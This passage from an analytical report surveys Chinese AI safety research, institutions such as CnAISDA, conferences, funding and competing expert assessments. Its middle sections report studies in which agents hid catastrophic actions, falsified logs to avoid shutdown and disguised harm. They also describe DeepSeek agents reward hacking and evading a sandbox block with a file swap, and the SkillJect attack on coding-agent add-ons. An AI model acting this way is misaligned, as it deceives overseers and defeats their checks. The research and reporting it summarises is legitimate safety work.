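AI research as a whole has also grown. The latest edition of Stanford's annual AI Index covers developments in 2025, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), so it can't serve as a baseline for Concordia's April 2026 figure. The best comparison would be with Chinese papers on large models, from which Concordia picks its safety papers. Safety research would have to grow faster than that group to show that Chinese scientists were giving it more of their attention.

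### Professors, one big laboratory and a few companies

Universities account for 20 of the 28 key groups. In 2024 the leading university groups included teams at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and most of the key groups were in Beijing or Shanghai. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

Concordia's selection rule probably favours universities because it requires names to recur at the end of author lists, where professors usually appear on their students' papers. A company team with changing authors could publish as much without qualifying.

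Companies often publish with academics. Xiaohongshu, a social media company, worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on a way for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. People would judge a critique of the AI's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer. Concordia AI reports that people often found this easier and more accurate than judging the answer, but that current models were poor at repeatedly criticising their own work. Alibaba's research academy studied a related problem on its own and found that a weak model supervised better after learning from a debate between two stronger ones.

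Research topics have changed along with the models. In 2024 alignment was the most common topic, and some groups had begun studying "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. By late 2025 AI Safety in China was highlighting papers on safer models for protein design and on agents that copy themselves. In spring 2026 it described a "flood" of work on agent security.

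### Agents that hide what they did

Three Chinese papers on agents reach related but partly conflicting results.

*Nuclear Deployed*, a March 2025 paper by researchers from Tsinghua University and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested 12 models in 14,400 simulations of crises such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose a catastrophic action without malicious instructions and then tried to cover it up. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous and deceptive.

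In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The researchers identified two main triggers. Agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, while agents serving a particular person or organisation bent the rules in that party's favour. Better reasoning didn't reduce misbehaviour, but it shifted agents from deception towards breaking rules openly and justifying it.

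The third paper, *AutoControl Arena*, comes from a Fudan University team around Yang Min. The team automated the building of test environments, using ordinary code for the parts that must stay consistent, such as files and databases, and a language model for the dialogue. Weaker agents caused harm in these tests because they were incompetent, while stronger ones learned to disguise harmful actions as legitimate work.

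The Tsinghua and Fudan papers therefore link greater ability with more concealment, while the Beijing paper links better reasoning with less. A count of papers doesn't show this disagreement. It matters for monitoring, because a supervisor can catch open rule-breaking by reading the log but may miss a disguised action. The difference may come from how the models were tested. In the Beijing study, every agent had to choose between failing and misbehaving, and a model that can use that choice to justify misbehaving may be less likely to hide it. Running the same models through both sets of tests would help settle the question.

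Counts also combine papers on attacks with papers on defences. *SkillJect* describes an attack that hides malicious code in add-on packages for coding agents and triggers it with innocent-looking instructions in the documentation. The attack worked 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a cruder version. Researchers at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that detects an agent's failure as it happens, guides the agent through the repair and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at detection and repair. Defenders need to know about attacks, but a rising count would be less reassuring if most of the growth came from papers like *SkillJect*.

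### Reward hacking at DeepSeek and Xiaomi

Some of the most practical safety work appears in engineering reports that a count could easily miss. When developers train an agent by reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the agent earns the score without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking, training reinforces the cheating.

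*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and one unit of the system handles about three million sandboxes a day. Some agents searched the system's logs for leftover answers and tried to forge messages from the user. Others looked for finished solutions outside the sandbox, for example by downloading newer versions of the software they were supposed to write.

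DeepSeek responded by blocking access to the logs and internal communication channels. To pass a test, one agent then tried to get around the block with a command that swaps the contents of two files, which would have let it read a protected file under another name. The attempt damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

DeepSeek also limits which websites and services an agent can reach during each task, and removes leftover answers before packaging a training environment. These measures are reasonable, but Huang and colleagues measured only the system's speed and use of computing resources, so readers can't tell how much cheating the controls prevented. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the controls address only part of the problem.

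Xiaomi found similar behaviour while training its model. When its agents had to repair faulty software, some of them found the published fix and copied it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a response combining special training data, cleaner environments, adversarial screening and checks throughout training. This appears in one subsection of a report on making the model more capable, so someone sorting papers by main subject would probably not count the report as safety research.

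CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released for this model still leaked information through the version history, the record of changes to the code. If that is right, Xiaomi had recognised the problem and described a remedy but had not fully applied it to the environments it released.

### From papers to products

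A paper makes a deployed model safer only if a developer uses its method, and a paper count doesn't measure that. Someone at the company has to test the method and build it into training, which takes staff time.

CMLKevin and Sun roughly estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. For the nine developers in this report, that would mean 45 to 90 people. Employees told them that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and consider delays too damaging. CMLKevin and Sun have useful contacts because lab employees take their courses, but they also have a reason to see a shortage, since they are seeking donations for a team to fill the gap they describe.

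Usage would be a better measure of influence than paper counts, because ten widely used tools would probably do more for safety than several hundred papers that nobody applied. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has released AgentDoG, a set of small models that watch an agent's actions, flag unsafe ones and explain what went wrong. Monitors could track how often people download these models and whether any large developer mentions them in a model card.

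Paper counts can understate what Chinese developers know because they leave out unpublished work. A company might solve a serious problem and keep the method secret, either for commercial reasons or because the details would help attackers. Counts of published test results can similarly understate how much developers test.

### Who pays for the research

No published figure shows how much money went to Chinese AI safety research in 2026, and the best available evidence is qualitative. Nick Corvino wrote in his October essay that independent researchers have "basically no money". He argued that China has few established full-time jobs for them and that the rules on charities and foreign funding favour work inside existing institutions. Universities dominate the key groups, which fits his argument, but they also dominate many other fields of research.

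Totals for charitable giving don't measure AI safety research. *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan Data, estimated that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. About three-quarters came from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, just under 10%.

That category covers every kind of science, and the published data don't show how much of the money went to AI safety. One yuan in every thousand would be 14.6 million yuan, enough for a fair number of salaries, while one in 100,000 would be 146,000 yuan, perhaps enough for one junior researcher.

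Donations also exclude state grants to universities and company spending on in-house safety teams, which together probably fund most of the papers Concordia counts. Without a list of recipients, even a precise total for donations to AI safety wouldn't show how much reached people outside universities and companies. Yishan Data plans to publish its figures every year but doesn't track AI safety separately.

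## Interviews, conference reports and expert judgement

Documents and counts show what Chinese institutions publish but seldom why, so outsiders have to talk to people to learn about motives. For example, Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments never published the safety frameworks they had promised. The American podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026, and his best guess, in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, is that companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping.

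Nobody could have learned that from a model card. But it may not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek published its own risk policy five months later.

### How Carnegie pieced together CnAISDA

The most thorough work of this kind is the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

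They traced the idea to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to the suggestion of a national institute. Over the following months, rumours spread, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up bodies that looked like bids for the role, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared. In September, the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official launch took place in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit.

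Some of the best evidence about CnAISDA came from small details. Its phone number and address are both at Tsinghua University. Its website was only in English, which suggests that it was meant for foreigners. The website did not mention Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, but she announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, so the authors concluded that she was closely connected to it. They couldn't fully explain why one member, an industrial development centre under MIIT, was included. It might provide administrative support or represent industry's interests among the many safety experts.

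Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA was meant to advise the government as well as represent China abroad. They believed that the experts behind it were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. CnAISDA had no apparent staff or budget of its own, while the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 people.

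People who helped found an organisation tend to give its founders a large part in its story, and this account centres on determined founders. Dated records such as Zeng's slide make the timeline trustworthy. The account of motives is harder to check, although the authors clearly didn't adopt the founders' view of the government's motives.

Later evidence supported one of their less certain findings. CnAISDA's leaders had told people that the government supported it. The authors found this credible but did not know which department was involved, and suggested it might be the economic planning commission. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre under that commission, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", as Concordia AI reported.

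The authors had also called that month's WAIC an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The result was mixed. CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety, and released the updated company pledge there. But the new text omitted the old one's references to agents and robots, and its commitment to prevent risks in "frontier fields" didn't specify which risks.

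Observers of the plenary differed even on who had signed. Concordia AI reported that five companies, including the phone maker Honor, had joined the original 17. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the three Carnegie authors, noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both accounts could be right if the organisers added new names to the old list without asking every company to sign again.

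A year later, CnAISDA was still mostly holding meetings. On 18 July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) lists itself and three others as co-hosts, and three of the four belong to Tsinghua. The Carnegie study would lead one to expect this, though a closed meeting may have achieved more than outsiders can see.

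### Who was in the room in Shanghai

*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) cites estimates that more than 200,000 people signed up for the 2026 conference, enough to crash the ticketing system. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among more than 100 at the 2025 conference, up from 15 in 2024. The subject had also become more prominent on the main stages.

The speakers at CnAISDA's 2025 plenary included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and the head of CAICT. Concordia AI describes speeches by two officials, Huo and a Shanghai vice mayor, neither of whom works for the CAC.

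That same week, Chinese and foreign experts signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. Of the signatories Concordia AI names, only Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, came from one of the nine main developers. The headline names at Concordia's own forum in 2026 were Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. None of them works for a main developer or the CAC.

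Such lists leave out less famous speakers, and company staff surely sat in some of the audiences. But the people who talk most about extreme risks at WAIC mostly don't decide whether to release a model, so a visitor who spends three days with them could easily overestimate how worried the companies are.

This probably explains why two observers writing for the Asia Society came away from WAIC 2026 with such different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to lab leaders and contacts close to the regulators, and reported that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities and that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Paul Triolo focused on the safety institutes, spoke on a panel himself, and saw a fast-growing community that foreigners should now take seriously.

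Both can be right about the people they met. Triolo also noted little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably the most capable tester, could demand access to a company's model before launch. The safety community could therefore become much more skilled without changing what the labs do.

DigiChina's *Forum* collected five specialists' views of the same conference. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America noticed that officials and academics "used careful language on stage", while smaller sessions covered practical questions, such as whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found it unclear whether Xi's phrase "loss of control" referred to what foreign researchers mean by misalignment.

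Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what developers could release. By early December, Beijing had drafted export controls but still required no tests for dangerous capabilities.

Visitors can also find things that monitors abroad miss. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI, where speakers named centres in Berkeley and London as their models. He could not find an English-language report of the event.

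### What people can safely say

Labenz reported his conversations under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Concordia AI and Carnegie also used the rule for a workshop they co-hosted at WAIC 2025. It helps a researcher in Beijing speak openly, but if three visitors report the same opinion, readers can't tell whether the visitors heard it from three people or from the same person.

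Fear of saying the wrong thing can lead people to voice concern about AI as well as to play down its dangers. Since Xi told WAIC in July 2026 that AI must remain under human control, Chinese scientists have risked little by agreeing, and may even please their superiors. Several Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, when they had no such speech to point to, so their signatures are better evidence of personal conviction than a similar statement would be now.

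Some subjects are still awkward to discuss. Labenz asked a professor who has published widely on AI safety whether colleagues had read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about the race to build superhuman AI. The professor said they hadn't, because it was "too political".

Remarks that don't serve the speaker's interests deserve more trust. Graylin's contacts gained nothing by telling him that labs treat safety as a matter of compliance. Their claim that more American chips would make Chinese AI safer deserves less trust, because they want the chips regardless of safety.

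Lab leaders also told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, despite the reported talks about limiting foreign access. Graylin suggested that the leaders might not have been told, officials might disagree, or the planned restriction might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The leaders may also have known more than they could tell a visitor. The October draft would allow most open releases, which best fits a narrower restriction.

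Observers have reason to be polite, since they want people to keep talking to them. Carnegie's partners in the 2025 workshop included two Tsinghua centres, just over a month after its study of an association based at Tsinghua. The study had still stated plainly that the association lacked staff and money. Concordia needs to be welcome in both China and the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. Labenz paid for his own trip and accepted only a few meals, but Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese developers, sponsored the episode.

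Analysts who stay in Washington don't have to please Chinese hosts. They also have fewer chances to hear that they have misunderstood something.

### What the polls asked

Surveys can reach people whom foreigners don't meet at conferences. In 2024 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published a survey that asked students at Tsinghua and Peking universities whether they would support "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems" worldwide for at least six months. About 43% opposed a pause, 35% supported one and 21% were neutral or unsure.

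The question came from a 2023 American open letter and is a poor measure of concern. A student could be very worried about AI and still oppose a pause because other countries might cheat or because a six-month pause seemed pointless. Students at China's two most prestigious universities, many of whom can expect to benefit from AI, are also not typical of the public. Like the earlier poll by The Paper, this poll doesn't show how many Chinese people fear that AI could escape human control.

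Journalists' impressions differ too. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that many in China find warnings of doom "remote and distinctly Western", and that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug and cutting off the internet. But AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) found that Western essays on AI safety do surprisingly well in Chinese technology media. An influential WeChat account summarised one of Dario Amodei's essays faithfully within a day. People who follow such accounts are probably more interested in AI than most.

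Labenz encountered similar confidence among officials and researchers that the state could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet by pressuring cloud companies and perhaps by looking for unusual electricity use. They seemed relaxed about open weights partly for this reason. He considered this a blind spot, since no other government could do the same and a pathogen designed abroad could still reach China.

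For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen specialists on China and AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examined what three senior Chinese scientists had said over the years and found their concerns broadly reasonable but sometimes vague on details. Sources like these are useful for explaining experts' opinions, but neither group is large or random enough to show how common a view is.

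### Three answers to one question

Sheehan judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024) that safety had already moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition. Analysts still disagree about how far it has moved up.

Brian Tse of Concordia expressed the most positive view in the title of his TIME article, which Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists as "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The best recent evidence for this view is a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However,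 the essay may reflect only the journal's view, and it didn't call for slower development.

Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, has also read too much into a speech. It saw the CAICT president's 2025 warning about weapons as a sign that important institutions took the danger seriously, but CAICT's report then left the subject out.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest think the concern is real but the institutions are weak. In AI Frontiers, they warned readers not to mistake relative progress for "a high absolute level of concern or action". They said they would watch whether companies kept their promises and whether CnAISDA took on a role inside China.

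In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) argues that the Chinese are mainly debating control against speed, rather than safety against speed as Americans do. In Lee's account, "control" chiefly means the Party's hold over information, data and social order. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology.

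Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay in which the state security minister, Chen Yixin, set out six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security, including faked videos of leaders that could set off unrest. On the other side of the debate, the economic planners and MIIT aim for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and similar tools by 2030. Lee accepts that China has people who work on frontier risk, but finds they have far less authority than either camp.

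The three answers are partly compatible, because a government can recognise a danger, spend little on it and worry more about something else. But they lead to different expectations. Elmgren, Singer and Guest named their own tests, and the other two tests in this table follow from what Tse and Lee argue.

| Judgement | What would count against it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China takes frontier risk seriously (Tse) | Leaders go on warning about loss of control, but no agency makes developers test for it | The voluntary national framework covers the risk, but no binding rule requires tests |
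| The concern is real but the institutions are weak (Elmgren, Singer and Guest) | Companies ignore their pledges, or CnAISDA gets the means to test models at home | The Seoul promises remain unfulfilled, and CnAISDA mainly holds meetings |
| The debate is mostly about political control (Lee) | A regulator holds back a politically acceptable model because of cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks | No known case, though the draft export rules would ban some malicious-code technology |

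The view of Elmgren, Singer and Guest fits this record best. Tse is right that Chinese leaders and experts now discuss extreme risks openly, and the *Qiushi* essay is hard to explain as a worry about censorship. Lee better describes what a Chinese developer has to fear this year, which is losing its licence to operate over a political mistake.

The strongest evidence against Lee would be the CAC holding back a chatbot because the model could provide too much information about pathogens. That might be hard to detect because the CAC doesn't publish its refusals, so outsiders would probably first hear of it from someone at the company who was willing to talk.
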